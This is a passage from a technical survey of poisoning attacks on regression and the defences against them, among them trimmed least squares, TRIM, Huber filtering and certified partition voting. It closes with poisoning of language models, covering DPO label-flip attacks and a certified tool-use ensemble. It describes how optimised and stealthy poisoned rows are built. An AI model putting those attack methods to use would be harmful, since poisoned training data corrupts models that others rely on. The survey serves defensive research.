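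Theorem 4.3 assumes i.i.d. clean rows, features with mean zero, identity covariance and bounded fourth moments, and independent noise with a bounded moment of some order k ≥ 2. A known covariance other than the identity is no obstacle, since the analyst can rescale the features. If ε is below an unspecified constant and n is at least of order p log p, then with probability 1 − O(δ)

$$\|\hat\beta-\beta^*\|_2\;\lesssim\;\sigma\left(\frac{p\log p}{n}+\varepsilon+\frac{\log(1/\delta)}n\right)^{1/2-1/k}.$$

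This bound applies to the output of an efficient algorithm after a number of rounds that grows only logarithmically with the size of the corruption. It requires neither the exact LTS solution nor a lucky starting point, so it removes the weakness that made the planted rows at x = 10 so damaging.

The rate is slow, however. With 10,000 rows, 20 features, 1% poisoning and noise with four finite moments, the expression is 0.36σ before multiplying by the hidden constant. Without poisoning it is still 0.28σ, although least squares on clean data would have an error of about 0.045σ. If the noise has only a finite variance, k is 2 and the exponent is zero, so the theorem guarantees an error of order σ at any sample size.

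The number of rows to trim is also awkward. The theorem sets m to a constant multiple of

$$p\log p+\varepsilon n+\log(1/\delta),$$

which is about 163 in this example if the constant is 1, although the attacker planted only 100 rows. The proof explains the extra rows. It counts clean rows with extreme noise, or extreme products of noise and features, as if the attacker had corrupted them, and the trimming budget has to cover them as well. What remains is noise with limited size on any 2m rows, and a deterministic lemma adapted from the analysis of CRR turns those limits into an error bound. The lemma requires that no 2m rows hold more than a quarter of the curvature of the full dataset. For Gaussian features with n far above p, this restricts m to about 2% of the rows, so the argument doesn't help a defender who fears 10% contamination.

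A filter needs the covariance to distinguish planted variance from natural variance. If the attacker places 1% of the rows ten standard deviations out in one direction, the variance there doubles. An analyst who expects a variance of one will notice this, but may see nothing wrong if the variance is known only to lie between one half and two. Pensia and colleagues cite a lower bound for statistical-query algorithms, a broad class of methods that use the data only through averages. When the covariance is unknown, these methods need roughly p² rows for an error that shrinks faster than √ε, which is about four million rows for 2,000 features.

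### Is trimming worse than the alternatives?

The same filter works better with another estimator. The Huber loss equals half the squared residual up to a threshold γ and grows linearly beyond it, so a row's pull on the fit is at most γ times its feature vector. Pensia and colleagues first subtract rows in pairs to make the noise symmetric (which can double the poisoned share), then filter the features and minimise the Huber loss. With γ of order σ and Gaussian features of known covariance, the error is at most of order

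$$\sigma\left(\sqrt{\frac pn}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}n}+\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}\right).$$

At 1% poisoning, the last term is 0.021σ, while the corresponding expression for exact LTS, $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)}$, is 0.21σ. The Huber loss is also convex, so it has no bad local minima.

No method can do much better than this. For Gaussian features and noise, two coefficient vectors a small distance d apart produce clean data whose distributions differ in a share d/(πσ) of their probability. An attacker under Huber's contamination model can cover up a difference of ε/(1 − ε) by choosing the planted rows so that both cases yield exactly the same distribution. Any estimator must then be wrong by at least d/2 in one of them, and the unavoidable error is about

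$$\frac\pi2\cdot\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\,\sigma,$$

or 0.016σ at 1% poisoning, even with unlimited data.

Pensia and colleagues left open whether the weaker rate for LTS comes from the estimator or from their analysis. For Gaussian data, most of the gap comes from the analysis. When only responses are corrupted, a short calculation gives the rate of Awasthi and colleagues, σε log(1/ε), with explicit constants.

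Consider any point where the search stops, and let t be the length of the error Δ. Because the fit is least squares on the kept rows, their residuals multiplied by their features sum to zero, and the pull of the kept corrupted rows has to balance that of the clean ones. Trimming limits the corrupted residuals: their squares add up to no more than those of the clean rows they displaced, at most about nT(ε)(σ² + t²). The argument for exact LTS used this limit but had none on the planted features. Here the squared components of the features along Δ add up to at most nT(ε). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the corrupted rows' pull along Δ is at most $nT(\varepsilon)\sqrt{\sigma^2+t^2}$. Up to 2m clean observations are missing from the fit, either corrupted or dropped, and their absence adds a similar term with T(2ε). Hence

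$$t\le\sigma\,\frac{A}{\sqrt{1-A^2}},\qquad A=T(\varepsilon)+T(2\varepsilon).$$

| Corrupted share of responses | Error limit at any stopping point |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.036σ |
| 1% | 0.23σ |
| 5% | 1.0σ |
| above about 8.6% | no limit |

These values hold for large samples when the analyst trims exactly m rows and the attacker sees everything and chooses which responses to change. At 0.1% corruption, the limit is about 1/250 of the 8.9σ from the 2015 proof. The same steps apply to planted features that have passed the filter, because the filter also limits how much any small set of rows can contribute, but the constants for that case are unknown.

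Trimming itself has a smaller disadvantage. An attacker can take the 1% of rows that lie furthest out in one direction and set their responses so that the residuals fall just inside the cutoff, which is about 2.6σ. The search can then stop with an error of roughly 0.09σ. As ε falls, the cutoff and the features of the chosen rows both grow like $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$, so the error is of order ε log(1/ε). The Huber loss caps the residual's contribution at γ, which removes one of the two square-root factors.

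Analysts who prefer LTS can improve its output afterwards. Given a first estimate $\hat\beta_1$ with error of order σ, Pensia and colleagues compute the vector

$$\hat\beta_1+(y_i-x_i^\top\hat\beta_1)\,x_i$$

for every row. When the features have identity covariance, the clean vectors have mean β\*, so a robust estimate of their mean is a new estimate of the coefficients. One such step brings the dependence on ε to √ε, and with sub-Gaussian data a second brings it to ε log(1/ε).

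### Sparse models with more features than rows

The filter needs more rows than features, so it cannot be applied directly to data with thousands of features and few rows. TORRENT has a sparse version that replaces each refit with a sparse one. For Gaussian features, the number of rows it needs is on the order of s log p times the ratio of the features' largest variance in any direction to their smallest. Its guarantee again covers only corrupted responses, and the corrupted share can be at most the same 1/65.

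*High Dimensional Robust Estimation of Sparse Models via Trimmed Hard Thresholding* (Liu, Li and Caramanis, 2019) allows ε-corruption of both features and responses. The algorithm computes a gradient for each row, which measures how that row's loss changes with each coefficient. For each coefficient separately, it drops the largest and smallest gradient values and averages the rest. It then uses these averages to take a gradient descent step, keeps the largest coefficients and sets the others to zero. Because the algorithm trims individual gradient values and never discards a whole row, a planted row can still influence some coefficients after its values for others have been dropped.

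For sub-Gaussian data the error is at most of order

$$\rho^2\sigma\left(\varepsilon\sqrt s\,\log(np)+\sqrt{\frac{s\log p}{n}}\right),$$

where ρ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature of the loss in sparse directions. The method doesn't need to know the covariance. With 10,000 rows, 2,000 features, ten non-zero coefficients, ρ = 1 and 1% poisoning, the first term is 0.53σ and the second 0.09σ, before constants. The theorem applies only while ε is below a constant multiple of $1/(\rho^2\sqrt s\log(np))$, which is 1.9% here if the constant is 1. With correlated features and ρ = 10 it is 0.019%. The proof also uses a fresh batch of rows for every step, although Liu and colleagues regard this as an artefact and reused the rows in their experiments.

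For corrupted responses alone, a convex method comes close to the best possible rate. Dalalyan and Thompson, in *Outlier-robust estimation of a sparse linear model using ℓ1-penalized Huber's M-estimator*, add a sparsity penalty to the Huber loss. Earlier proofs for this estimator gave an error that grew like √ε. Those proofs bounded the errors in the coefficients and in the estimated response shifts together, and the shifts are harder to estimate. Dalalyan and Thompson use the joint bound only as a first step, then return to the equation for the coefficients alone. With probability at least 1 − 4δ, and if the features are uncorrelated with unit variance, the error is at most a constant times

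$$\sigma\left(\sqrt{\frac{s\log(p/\delta)}{n}}+\varepsilon\log(n/\delta)\right).$$

The paper describes its constants as too large to be of practical relevance. With a million rows, 2,000 uncorrelated Gaussian features and δ = 0.05, the conditions printed in the main text for the intermediate theorems allow a combined total of at most one non-zero coefficient or corrupted response. Ten non-zero coefficients and a single corrupted response would require about eight million rows. A supplement gives better constants. In the accompanying simulation, with 1,000 rows and 100 features, the estimator's error grew in proportion to ε up to 25% corruption, so the method performed far better against that simple attack than the theorem guarantees.

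Dalalyan and Thompson also sketch an extension to planted features, in which the analyst first deletes every row with an unusually large value in any single feature. The argument then works only if the square of the number of planted rows is below roughly n/log(np). If the hidden constant is 1, that allows about 200 planted rows in a million, and the permitted share falls as the dataset grows.

Sasai and Fujisawa (2025), in *Outlier Robust and Sparse Estimation of Linear Regression Coefficients*, adapted the approach of filtering followed by the Huber loss to sparse models. They allow ε-corruption, and the clean noise needs only a finite variance. The features must be sub-Gaussian, with a further independence condition. When the analyst knows the covariance and the features are uncorrelated with unit variance, the part of the error due to poisoning is of order

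$$\sigma\left(\sqrt\varepsilon\,\sqrt{s\sqrt{\frac{\log(p/s)}n}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}n}}\;+\;\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}\right).$$

The second term matches the error bound for the filtered Huber estimator with few features. Sasai and Fujisawa cite a result that a term of this size is unavoidable even with a single feature. The limit for Huber's weaker attacker is slightly better, of order ε. The first term comes from having many features, and it shrinks slowly as n grows. With 10,000 rows, 2,000 features, ten non-zero coefficients and 1% poisoning, it is 0.050σ, more than twice the second term. It falls to the order of ε only when n reaches about s² log(p/s)/ε², or 5.3 million rows in this example. Ordinary sparse regression needs a number of rows proportional to s, not s². Researchers have linked similar quadratic requirements in related problems to the limits of efficient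 computation, but Sasai and Fujisawa leave open whether this applies to their problem.

If the covariance is unknown, the error from poisoning grows like √ε. If the attacker can change only the responses, the quadratic requirement no longer applies and the poisoning term is $\sigma\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$, even when the covariance is unknown. The analyst must still supply approximate values of s, σ and the number of corrupted rows.

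### The guarantees side by side

The table leaves out constant factors and ordinary sampling error. Every entry assumes i.i.d. clean rows or conditions shown to hold for such rows. "Known covariance" refers to the covariance of the clean features. The exact LTS entry applies to Gaussian data.

| Method | What the attacker may change | Error from poisoning | Order of rows needed | Polynomial time | Explicit constants |
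|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact LTS | Features and responses | σ√(ε log(1/ε)) | p | No | Yes |
| Yang, Lozano and Aravkin, sparse LTS at a local minimum | Responses, by a limited amount | σ√(ε log p) | s log p | Yes | No |
| TORRENT, Bhatia and colleagues | Responses | σ | p | Yes | Partly |
| CRR, Bhatia and colleagues | Responses, without seeing the data | None up to ε = 1/20,000 | p log(np) | Yes | Only for ε |
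| Filtered LTS, known covariance, Pensia and colleagues | Features and responses | σε^(1/2 − 1/k) | p log p | Yes | No |
| Filtered Huber, known covariance, Gaussian features, Pensia and colleagues | Features and responses | σε√log(1/ε) | p | Yes | No |
| Trimmed gradients, Liu and colleagues | Features and responses | σε√s log(np) | s log p | Yes | No |
| Sparse Huber, Dalalyan and Thompson | Responses | σε log n | s log p | Yes | Yes, but only for minute ε |
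| Sparse filtered Huber, known covariance, Sasai and Fujisawa | Features and responses | σε√log(1/ε) | s² log(p/s)/ε² | Yes | No |
| Sparse filtered Huber, unknown covariance, Sasai and Fujisawa | Features and responses | σ√ε | s² log(p/s) | Yes | No |
| Sparse Huber, Sasai and Fujisawa | Responses | σε√log(1/ε) | s log(p/s) | Yes | No |

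## TRIM, a trimmed-loss defence tested on medical, loan and housing data

Many guarantees for filtered and sparse estimators require clean features with a known covariance or light tails. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, argued that real datasets usually violate such assumptions. They introduced TRIM, a version of the fit-trim-refit search, to defend regression models against poisoning. They also proved an error bound that requires no assumptions about the data's distribution, and tested TRIM against attacks they designed.

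### The attacker and the datasets

Jagielski and colleagues scale every feature and response to lie between 0 and 1. The attacker can add rows anywhere in that range but can't alter or remove clean ones. If there are h clean rows and the attacker adds m = αh, the dataset has n = (1 + α)h rows. (The paper itself writes n for the clean rows alone.) The poisoning rate is the planted share of the whole dataset,

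$$\varepsilon=\frac mn=\frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha},$$

which is always smaller than α. At a 20% rate, the highest in the experiments, α is 0.25, or one planted row for every four clean ones. The analyst has to tell TRIM how many rows the attacker planted, and TRIM then keeps h rows.

The researchers used the health dataset, which covers 5,700 patients, to predict doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. They used the other two to predict interest rates on peer-to-peer loans and the sale prices of 1,460 houses. After they converted categories into columns of zeros and ones, the health data had 167 features, the loan data 89 and the housing data 275. Each experiment used about 1,400 records, a third of them for training, so the housing model had roughly 470 training rows for its 275 features.

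The attacker chooses planted rows to maximise the error of a model trained on the clean and planted rows together. The strongest attacks start from copies of real rows, move each response to the opposite side of the range, and then adjust the rows step by step in whichever direction increases the error. A faster attack called StatP draws rows from a Gaussian distribution with the mean and covariance of the training data. It then pushes every feature to 0 or 1 and picks the response, 0 or 1, that gives the larger loss. In most cases, attacks built on a substitute dataset did about as much damage as those built on the training data itself.

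### A short proof and what it covers

The theorem for TRIM (Theorem 2 in the paper) concerns the exact minimiser $\hat\beta$ of the trimmed sum of squares. Let C be the h clean rows, $\hat\beta_C$ the least-squares fit to them, and $\hat K$ the h rows that the exact trimmed fit keeps. The proof opens with the same comparison as the argument for exact LTS, with $\hat\beta_C$ in place of β\*:

$$\sum_{i\in\hat K}r_i(\hat\beta)^2\;\le\;\sum_{i\in C}r_i(\hat\beta_C)^2 .$$

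At most αh of the kept rows are planted, so at least (1 − α)h are clean. Call these clean rows G. Dropping the planted rows from the left side and dividing by (1 − α)h gives

$$\frac{1}{(1-\alpha)h}\sum_{i\in G}r_i(\hat\beta)^2\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac1h\sum_{i\in C}r_i(\hat\beta_C)^2 .$$

The mean squared error (MSE) of the poisoned fit on the clean rows it keeps is therefore at most 1/(1 − α) times the MSE of the clean fit on all clean rows. For ridge regression and the lasso, the bound uses the clean fit's MSE plus its penalty.

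Jagielski and colleagues state that the factor is at most 1.25 for α up to 20%. An α of 20% corresponds to a poisoning rate of only 16.7%. At the 20% poisoning rate in their experiments, α is 25% and the factor is 1.33.

Unlike the error limit for exact LTS, this bound doesn't require a linear model or any curvature in the clean data, but it doesn't limit the error in the coefficients. It also applies only to the exact fit, and TRIM's search may stop at a local minimum with a higher loss.

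The second half of the proof doesn't depend on minimality. For any coefficients and any h kept rows, the average squared residual on the clean rows among them is at most the average kept loss divided by 1 − α. An analyst who has an upper limit on α can compute this bound from the dataset, but it guarantees only that the fit agrees with the kept clean rows, which were already selected for small residuals.

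### From the kept rows to all clean rows

A user of the model needs it to be accurate on new data, and the clean rows that the fit dropped may be the ones that matter. Jagielski and colleagues rely on a "stationary assumption" about the clean data. They say it makes the error on the kept clean rows close to the error on all clean rows "regardless of the choices of" coefficients and subset, provided α is small enough. That would hold for a subset drawn at random, but TRIM selects the subset using residuals from a fit that the attacker influences.

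Suppose 80 of 100 clean rows have x = 0.1 and the other 20 have x = 0.9. In each group, half the responses lie 0.05 above the line y = x and half lie 0.05 below it, so the clean fit has an MSE of 0.0025. An attacker adds 25 rows at (0.9, 0.1), for a poisoning rate of 20%. These rows stay within the limits on features and responses.

The exact minimiser with h = 100 is an almost flat line at a height of about 0.1. It keeps all 25 planted rows and 75 of the clean rows at x = 0.1, and drops every clean row at x = 0.9. Its MSE on the clean rows it keeps is 0.0025, within the theorem's limit of 0.0033, but its MSE over all the clean rows is 0.13, 52 times that of the clean fit. Ordinary least squares on all 125 rows has a lower MSE over the clean rows, 17 times that of the clean fit. TRIM's search reaches the same line as the exact minimiser from a least-squares start and from most random starts,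 so a better search would not help.

The planted rows outnumber the clean ones at x = 0.9, and the trimmed loss cannot be used to tell which group is genuine. Rare categories are vulnerable in the same way, and the housing data contain many columns of zeros and ones.

Even without such groups, the factor for all clean rows is larger than 1/(1 − α). For Gaussian features and noise in large samples, the error limit for exact LTS implies a worst-case factor of 1/(1 − T), where T is again the fraction of a sum of squared Gaussian values that comes from the largest α share of its terms.

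| Poisoning rate | α | Theorem's factor, kept clean rows | Worst-case factor, all clean rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.042 | 1.04 | 1.3 |
| 12% | 0.136 | 1.16 | 2.1 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 1.33 | 3.6 |

At the 20% rate, the worst attack leaves an MSE of 1.33σ² on the clean rows that the fit keeps, which equals the theorem's bound, and 10.5σ² on the quarter of clean rows that it drops. The bound is therefore tight, but it understates the damage because it covers only the kept rows. Attacks that approach the factors in the last column place their rows far outside the clean range. Limits on the feature values would rule out these attacks, but Theorem 2 does not use such limits.

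### How TRIM performed

Without a defence, the attacks raised the MSE to as much as 155.7 times that of the unpoisoned model. At a 20% poisoning rate, they changed the predicted warfarin dose for half of the patients by at least 139% under the lasso and 151% under ridge regression. For a tenth of patients, the change was at least 359% under the lasso and 460% under ridge regression. An 8% poisoning rate was enough to change the predicted dose by 75% for half of the patients.

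TRIM kept the MSE within 1% of the unpoisoned model's for ridge regression and the lasso on all three datasets, except in one case, where it was 6.4% lower. The search took about 0.02 seconds on the housing data.

The other defences did much worse than TRIM. Jagielski and colleagues tested the Huber loss and RANSAC, which fits models to random subsets and rejects those that leave too many outliers. They also tested RONI (Reject On Negative Impact), which drops a row if including it makes predictions worse on a small sample. On ridge models, the Huber loss raised the MSE to 3.28 times its undefended level and RONI raised it by 18%. RANSAC lowered it, but only to 4.66 times the MSE of the unpoisoned model. A fourth method, by Chen, Caramanis and Mannor, has a guarantee for sub-Gaussian features with identity covariance. These datasets don't satisfy that condition, and the method's MSE on them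 was up to 63,087 times that of the undefended model.

The theorem doesn't explain these results, which reflect how well TRIM's search worked. A factor of 1.33 on a subset of rows cannot imply an error within 1% on test data. TRIM probably did well because the planted rows were easy to find. The attacks optimised their rows against an undefended model, so their objective did not favour rows that TRIM would keep, and many of the rows were at the edges of the range. The researchers also gave TRIM the exact number of planted rows.

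### When nobody knows the poisoned share

Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, objected to that last advantage, since a real defender doesn't know how many rows are poisoned and there may have been no attack. They planted rows equal to 4% of the data in the same three datasets and ran TRIM with assumed rates from 0% to 10%. The test error was lowest when the assumed rate was correct. A lower guess left planted rows in the fit, while a higher one discarded useful clean rows.

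Like the limit for exact LTS, the theorem fails if the analyst trims too few rows. If the analyst trims k too many, a similar argument still works, but the bound covers k fewer clean rows.

Müller and colleagues proposed a variant, iTrim, which runs TRIM at a series of assumed poisoning rates and records the average loss on the kept rows. In their experiments, this loss fell steeply while planted rows remained and then levelled off. iTrim chooses the first rate at which a further step changes the loss by less than a threshold, which they set at 0.001. Thresholds from 0.0001 to 0.05 worked about equally well.

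The tests covered 26 datasets and seven kinds of regression model, including neural networks. The attack, Flip, copies real rows and moves each response to the far end of its range. Both defences were set for a maximum poisoning rate of 14%, while the true rate ranged from 0% to 10%. iTrim consistently had a lower test error than TRIM, especially when the true rate was far below 14%.

On the warfarin data they planted only 2% poisoned points, about as much data as an average member of the consortium of 59 contributors had supplied. The median absolute error across the seven models rose from 8.49 to 11.07, and the number of patients with an acceptable predicted dose (within 20% of the correct one) fell by 21%. iTrim brought the error back to 8.51. Huber regression's error rose only from 8.40 to 8.46, even without a defence. It had failed badly against the optimised attacks of 2018, so the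 ranking of defences under one attack is a poor guide to their ranking under another.

iTrim's rule relies on planted rows having large residuals. In the example with 25 rows at (0.9, 0.1), the average kept loss of the exact fit falls from 0.059 without trimming to 0.0019 when the analyst trims 20 rows, and then hardly changes. With steps of five rows, the rule settles on 25. That is the true number of planted rows, yet all 25 rows that the fit discards are clean.

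Some estimation problems do have a selection rule with a guarantee. Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022), in *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*, run an estimator at several assumed shares of corrupted data, each with a known error limit, and choose the smallest share whose output agrees with the outputs at all larger shares. Two outputs agree if the distance between them is at most the sum of their error limits. Apart from a small allowance for the spacing of the shares tried, the error is at most three times the limit that would apply if the analyst knew the true share.

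Jain and colleagues leave regression to future work, but their argument applies to any estimate with such limits. For exact LTS with Gaussian data and a known σ, it would give a limit of about 0.93σ at 1% poisoning, which is worse than the 0.22σ limit from simply trimming 10% of the rows.

The rule fails when σ is also unknown. Suppose 90% of the observed values are 0 and 10% are 1. An attacker may have added the ones to clean values that were all 0, in which case σ is zero and the true mean is 0. Or there may have been no attack, in which case the true mean is 0.1. Jain and colleagues use a similar pair of cases to show that no method can achieve an error proportional to σ√ε for every σ and ε.

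In practice, analysts fall back on a conventional limit, such as the quarter of rows that LTS usually trims. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience*, suggest assuming a poisoning rate of 20%.

### Random subsets and a misleading measure of error

Wen and colleagues also proposed a defence called Proda, which resembles the random starts of Fast-LTS. It draws many groups of γ rows and fits a model to each group. For each model it selects the rows with the smallest errors, as many as there are clean rows, and refits. The refitted model with the lowest MSE on its own rows wins. The method needs at least one group without planted rows, and the number of groups that makes this almost certain is

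$$\frac{\log(10^{-5})}{\log\!\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^\gamma\big)},$$

where 10⁻⁵ is the accepted chance of failure. Since γ must exceed the number of features, the cost explodes in high dimensions. At 20% poisoning, a group size of 9 requires about 80 groups and a group size of 50 requires about 807,000. The full housing data, with 275 features, would require about 6 × 10²⁷. The researchers ran the defence tests on only the first three to eight features of each dataset.

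The Proda paper presents Proda as faster than TRIM in the worst case, because TRIM might have to go through every possible set of kept rows. The number of such sets is only an upper limit on the rounds TRIM can take, and the paper gives no dataset on which TRIM comes close to it. In the paper's own timing estimates, TRIM took 0.021 seconds on average, while Proda took 807 seconds with groups of 50 at 20% poisoning.

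Wen and colleagues advise overestimating the poisoning rate. When they assumed 10% and the true rate was 20%, the MSE on the housing data was 0.075, compared with 0.03 for clean data. When they assumed 20% and the true rate was 4%, it was 0.002. Müller and colleagues found that overestimating the rate increases the error, but they measured the error on separate test data, which is the better guide to the harm from trimming too much. Wen and colleagues calculated the MSE on the rows the defence kept, and discarding the worst-fitted rows lowers that figure whether or not the model improves. On the bike-sharing data it fell to around 10⁻¹⁹.

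The same caution applies to Nopt, the attack from Wen and colleagues. At a 20% poisoning rate, it produced an MSE 1.2 to 4 times that of the 2018 attack. However, its objective includes the planted rows' own residuals, so a planted row can raise the objective just by being far from the regression line. Under the Proda defence, the two attacks left almost identical errors.

### Attacks that stay close to the clean data

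The strongest evidence against TRIM comes from attacks that give up some damage to avoid detection. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty to the attacker's objective. The attacker still wants a large prediction error, but is penalized for planted rows that lie more than one residual standard deviation from the clean fit. A weight between 0 and 1 sets the balance between damage and stealth. The attacker sees the training data but doesn't know which defence the analyst will use.

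The experiments tested linear regression on four datasets, covering loans, heart disease, Boston house prices and the energy use of appliances. Stealthier attacks did less damage to an undefended model, but at the stealthiest setting, most defences left a larger error than no defence. In a synthetic example, an attack defeated TRIM just by limiting how extreme its planted values were. TRIM rejected several genuine rows and none of the planted ones, and its line ended up further from the clean fit than the undefended line.

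TRIM usually worked well at low poisoning rates and worse at high ones. In another synthetic example, it began to miss planted rows when the poisoning rate reached about 24%, even though the researchers had given it the correct number of planted rows. They suggest that so many planted rows pull the fit towards themselves until the clean rows have errors at least as large as theirs.

These results are consistent with Theorem 2. At a 24% rate the theorem's factor is 1.46, and it applies only to the clean rows that the exact fit keeps. A badly poisoned line can satisfy that limit, as the flat line in the earlier example does. The researchers ran TRIM's search, so the experiments don't show whether the exact minimiser would have done better. They do undermine the inference from the kept rows to all clean rows, and the hope that TRIM's error would stay within 1% of the clean model's under other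 attacks.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues developed BayesClean, a defence that does not require an assumed poisoning rate. It fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives each prediction a variance, and rejects rows that are too far from the prediction relative to that variance. Planted rows that conflict with the clean ones increase the estimated variance, so the band of acceptable rows widens as poisoning grows. BayesClean was competitive with other defences at low poisoning rates and better than most of them above 20% to 30%, including against stealthy attacks. The researchers do not prove a limit on BayesClean's error, and the analyst still has to choose how wide the band is relative to the variance, although the researchers used the same setting throughout.

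Trimming still performs very well when the corrupted rows are outliers. *Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data* (2026) compares ways of training models whose predictions feed into an optimisation problem, such as finding the shortest route. With Gaussian noise added to some of the training labels, three rounds of trimming and refitting gave the best result in every setting. The trimming used the true corruption rate, and according to the paper, such methods also need a well-specified model and corrupted labels that are outliers.

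*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) adapts TRIM to training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, where an attacker swaps some of the preferences. The defence again takes the number of corrupted examples, K, as an input, and reduces to ordinary training when K is zero. The paper separately tests how a wrong K affects training on clean data.

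## Guarantees from voting over separate parts of the data

TRIM's theorem requires no assumptions about the distribution of the data, but it bounds only the average error on the clean rows that the fit keeps. A doctor cannot use it to determine whether poisoning could have changed one patient's warfarin dose.

Voting can answer that question, again without assumptions about the distribution. The analyst splits the rows into separate parts, trains one model on each part, and takes the median of their predictions. A planted row affects only the model for its own part, so an attacker has to plant many rows to move the median far.

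### Counting the models

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, introduced this defence for classifiers, where the prediction is the label with the most votes. They assign each row to a part with a hash function, which turns the row's contents into a number. The assignment must depend only on the row itself. If the analyst cut the file into consecutive blocks instead, adding one row at the top would push a row across every boundary and change every model. Training must also be repeatable, so they sort the rows within each part and fix the random seed.

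Preprocessing can also break the guarantee. If the analyst standardises features using the mean of the whole dataset, one extreme row changes the inputs to every model.

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, extended the method to regression by taking the median. Suppose there are M models, with M odd, and N of them predict at most u. The median stays at or below u as long as (M + 1)/2 of the predictions do. Each inserted or deleted row can push at most one prediction above u, so the median can't exceed u after

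$$k=N-\frac{M+1}{2}$$

insertions and deletions. The same count works for a lower limit, and the certificate for a band is the smaller of the two numbers.

Suppose 101 models predict the price of a house that sold for \$200,000, and any prediction within 15% of that price, from \$170,000 to \$230,000, is acceptable. If four models predict less than \$170,000, 88 fall within the range and nine predict more than \$230,000, then 92 models are at or below the upper limit and 97 are at or above the lower one. The median stays within a limit as long as at least 51 models do, which leaves margins of 41 and 46. An attacker who inserts or deletes up to 41 rows therefore cannot move the median out of the range. Even if all 101 predictions were within the range, the certificate would cover only 50 rows.

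The certified number is lower under ε-corruption, because replacing a row counts as one deletion and one insertion, which may affect two different parts. A certificate for 41 insertions and deletions therefore covers 20 replacements.

A band around the true value is useful for testing a method, but in practice the analyst doesn't know the true value. The analyst can instead sort the 101 predictions. After k changes, the median must still lie between the (51 − k)th and the (51 + k)th of them. The analyst can compute this certificate without knowing σ or β\*. If k of the rows in hand are already planted, the prediction from the clean rows alone lies in the same interval. The certificate holds even if rows are duplicated or otherwise dependent. However, it only limits the attacker's effect, and the prediction from clean data may still be wrong.

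### The loss of accuracy

More parts allow a larger certificate but leave fewer rows for each model. With b rows per part there are n/b models, and the certificate can cover at most about half that many poisoned rows. The tolerated share of the data is at most about 1/(2b), so protection against 10% poisoning would require parts of at most about five rows.

Hammoudeh and Lowd tested the method on five regression datasets, using ridge regression or boosted decision trees for the individual models. The table shows results for the largest number of models they tried on each dataset. The percentages are shares of test predictions within the stated tolerance of the true value. The last two columns count only those predictions that the certificate also guarantees will stay within that tolerance.

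| Dataset | Training rows | Tolerance | One model on all rows, no guarantee | Models in the vote | Certified against one changed row | Certified against more changed rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames house prices | 2,600 | 15% | 90% | 251 | 63% | 52% against 20 rows |
| Austin house prices | 12,000 | 15% | 71% | 701 | 44% | 35% against 40 rows |
| Diamond prices | 48,000 | 15% | 74% | 1,001 | 75% | 56% against 150 rows |
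| Temperatures | 308,000 | 3°C | 86% | 3,001 | 87% | 68% against 600 rows |
| Life expectancy | 2,600 | 3 years | 93% | 201 | 63% | 47% against 30 rows |

The row counts in the last column are between 0.2% and 1.2% of the training data. Splitting caused no drop on the diamond and temperature data, where each model still had about 50 to 100 rows. On the other three datasets it caused a drop of 27 to 30 percentage points. Each Ames model had about ten rows for 253 features, so the drop there is unsurprising.

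The certificates for different predictions all hold at the same time. An attacker who changes 600 rows of the temperature data can't push any of the 68% of predictions that are certified outside the allowed range. A single attack may not be able to push all of the remaining predictions outside it either.

A simpler predictor, which takes the median response among the half of the training rows nearest to the new row, tolerates more poisoning because an inserted row can displace only one neighbour. On the Ames data, it certified 40% of predictions against 80 changed rows, or 3% of the data. But even with one changed row, only 54% of its predictions on the Ames data and 16% on the diamond data were within the tolerance.

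Letting the parts overlap helps a little. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) developed this method for classifiers. Hammoudeh and Lowd's regression version raised the certified share on the Ames data from 52% to 56% against 20 poisoned rows. Because each row affects several models when parts overlap, finding the exact certificate is NP-hard, so Hammoudeh and Lowd used an integer-programming solver with a time limit.

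Classifiers show the same trade-off between accuracy and protection. With 1,200 models trained on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi reached 96% accuracy and certified half of the test images against 448 insertions or deletions. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of 50,000 photographs, 50 models reached 70% accuracy and certified half of the test images against nine insertions or deletions. With 250 models, accuracy fell to 56% and the certified number of changes fell to five, because the weaker models disagreed more often.

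*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) suggests that this trade-off is largely unavoidable. If the conjecture is right, voting with the most data-efficient learner comes within a constant factor of the best possible protection.

### Certificates for language models

Voting works with any kind of model. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) applied it to OLMo-2-1B, a one-billion-parameter language model. They divided 50,000 examples of software tool use into 500 parts and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each. For the median test request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the ensemble call a different valid tool. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. Running all the copies in turn on one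 graphics processor took 150 seconds per request, compared with 0.3 for the original model.

Longer outputs are harder to certify, because changing one token (a word or piece of a word) alters the context for every later one. Ghitu and Wicker have the models vote on each token before moving to the next, and a passage's certificate is the smallest among its tokens. They tested this on human preference data split into 20 parts, using models with one to four billion parameters. Plain voting certified about the first six tokens on average against one changed example, and less than one token against nine. A weaker certificate, which only rules out one specified harmful answer, still covered eight or nine tokens against nine changes.

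The ensemble resisted an actual attack better than its certificates guaranteed. With 10% of the preference data poisoned, the attack succeeded up to 49% of the time on single models and at most 6% on ensembles.

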